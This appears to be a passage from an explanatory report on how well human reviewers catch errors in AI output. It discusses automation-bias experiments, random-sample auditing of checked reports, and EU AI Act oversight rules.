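Reviewers of AI text can also answer the question themselves before they see the AI's answer, which gives them an opinion to compare with it. But in a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who did this often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. All the physicians answered alone first, so the study can't show whether they would have done even worse without that step.

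The extra time needed depends on the task. Answering a multiple-choice question before seeing the AI's answer takes a minute or two, but an analyst who researched a supplier before opening the AI's report would have done most of the work the AI was supposed to save. It would be quicker to look up a few important figures first and then compare them with the report. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on a related method, in which the AI withholds its direct answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers, but often took longer and did not reliably get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

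Other procedures require an action after the reviewer has seen the output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested one of these with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure given with each table was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. They also randomly varied three conditions.

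| Condition | Effect on the errors people caught | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| People who flagged a figure had to type the correct one | Caught fewer | Fewer correct figures flagged |
| First three figures all wrong, instead of all right | No significant change | None significant |
| Bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth | No significant change | None significant |

Having to type a correction made flagging more work than accepting, so people made fewer flags, both correct and mistaken. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for people's characteristics. In real work, where most AI figures may be right, the requirement could raise overall accuracy while causing people to miss more errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that the first group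 has no reason to avoid flagging.

A larger bonus might still have an effect, since this one was small and only one person in ten could win it. It is more surprising that the first three figures had no effect, because people in the inspection experiments seemed to stay alert when the first checker made visible mistakes. But here nobody told participants which figures had been wrong, and three tables may be too few to change their expectations.

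People's attitudes predicted their results better than any of the three conditions did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, though they also wrongly flagged more correct figures. About half the participants had answered questions about their attitudes a week earlier. Since nobody can assign attitudes at random, the correlation doesn't show that making people more sceptical would help.

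People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they had to apply the reporting rules to spot. They spent about as long on tables with correct figures (55 seconds) as on tables with wrong ones (54 seconds). A procedure that makes people look longer may do little to help them catch errors they don't know how to recognise. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the supplied figures made people catch fewer errors.

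PaperTrail makes the evidence more prominent instead of requiring an extra action. It splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches each to claims and evidence in the source papers, and shows which claims have no support and what the answer left out. Its developers compared it with ordinary source citations in a study of 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Every participant used both, each time questioning a chatbot about four papers on Mars exploration and editing an AI-written text of about 300 words.

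| | Ordinary citations | Claims matched to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, but confidence and the amount of editing did not change significantly. By contrast, when Kim and colleagues added sources to answers without explanations, people caught more errors even though they rated the AI's justification more highly.

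However, Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they caught. Correcting one wrong number could matter more than rewriting a paragraph. They also displayed evidence with the chatbot's answers but counted edits to a separate draft, so people could have become more careful with the answers without changing the draft much. With 26 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

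Lack of time was probably part of the problem, because reviewers can't correct the additional errors a display reveals if they have no time to do so. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

Showing people where they have looked doesn't seem to work either. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports that displaying people's own eye movements did not help them find the parts of an image they had missed. A progress bar showing how much of a report someone has opened may be no better.

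### Choosing what people read

An organisation can have people read all the output, only what the automated check flags, or the flagged output plus a random sample of what passed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain an error. The check flags 150 reports, including 70 with an error, and passes the other 850, including 30 with an error. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the reports they read.

| | Read everything | Read flagged reports only | Read flagged reports and a tenth of the rest |
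|---|---|---|---|
| Reports read | 1,000 | 150 | 235 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 56 | 58 |
| Errors that escape | 20 | 44 | 42 |

Reading everything catches the most errors but takes more than four times as long as the third option. It can also defeat the purpose of using AI. In American Banker's article, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The table may overstate the share of errors caught with this option too, because someone who reads 850 passed reports with few errors may start catching less than 80% of them.

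Reading only flagged reports saves the most time, and it can work well when the check is very good, as in the Spanish screening trial. Wolfe, in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, argued that letting radiologists skip even a quarter or a third of cases would save substantial time. But an organisation that reads only flagged reports never sees the 30 errors in the unflagged ones. It can count the check's false alarms, but it can't count the misses unless someone outside complains. If the check stopped working on a new type of document, reviewers would see fewer flags and might conclude that the AI had improved.

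The random sample hardly reduces the number of escaped errors, but it lets the organisation estimate how many errors the check passes. On average, 3 of the 85 sampled reports would contain an error. If careful auditors found 3, the estimate would be 3.5%, or 30 of the 850, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%. The organisation would therefore have to combine several batches before relying on the figure. If auditors checked 300 randomly chosen passed reports, missed nothing and found no errors, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed reports contain one.

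Reading everything could reveal the same errors, but a low error count in the passed output would be hard to interpret, because either the check is good or the reviewers have relaxed because the output passed. An auditor with a small sample can read each report thoroughly, and the organisation can hide the check's verdict and mix passed reports with flagged ones so that the auditor doesn't expect the passed reports to be clean. In practice, the random sample is therefore the only one of the three that gives a usable estimate of what the check misses.

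The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose which passed reports to read, they will probably pick those that look suspicious, and the estimate won't apply to the rest. Sampling only the reports the model is least confident about has the same weakness. Most of the errors left by the DeepMind filter were in sentences that the fact-checker was confident about, and the researchers knew about them only because trained raters had labelled every sentence.

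In the example, the errors reviewers find in the flagged reports, combined with the audit's estimate of how many are in the others, show that the check stops about 70% of errors. Planted errors show what share of the remaining errors people catch. To compute the break-even rate, the organisation also needs to know how many errors people would catch without the check. It could estimate this by withholding the check from a random set of reports, though people whose skills have faded would catch fewer errors than they once did.

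### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. An AI report about a supplier would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. A separate article requires organisations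 that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act, passed in 2024, was originally due to apply these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. It wanted the change to take effect before the first deadline, so the date for a particular system may have changed, and the version of the Act in force gives the current one.

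US policymakers rely on the same idea. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) notes that human review appears in both the White House's national AI framework and emerging state legislation, but questions the assumption that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output.

The main criticism is that having someone in a position to catch errors doesn't mean they will. Hiring is one of the uses the European rules cover. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people choosing between job candidates showed little bias without AI suggestions. When the suggestions were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time, even though they were free to disregard them.

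Warning overseers about automation bias may not be enough, since warnings did not reliably prevent it in the mammogram and DeepMind experiments. Requiring two people to confirm a match could help if they work separately, though human double checks have a mixed record.

One reply is that oversight has purposes besides finding errors. Someone has to be able to stop a malfunctioning system, correct a decision after a complaint and answer for the result. A reviewer who misses most errors can still do these things. This is a good reason to keep the duty of oversight, but not to rely on the reviewer to catch errors.

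Another reply is that the Act doesn't depend on oversight alone, since it also requires developers to test accuracy, keep logs and monitor systems after they go into use. Its demand for effective oversight could also be read as requiring evidence that people catch errors, which planted errors and random audits could provide. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and prescribes no such test, so an organisation could appoint trained reviewers and give them a stop button without learning how many errors they miss.

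European aviation rules are more specific. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of the planted threats must take further training and pass a test before returning to work, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues.
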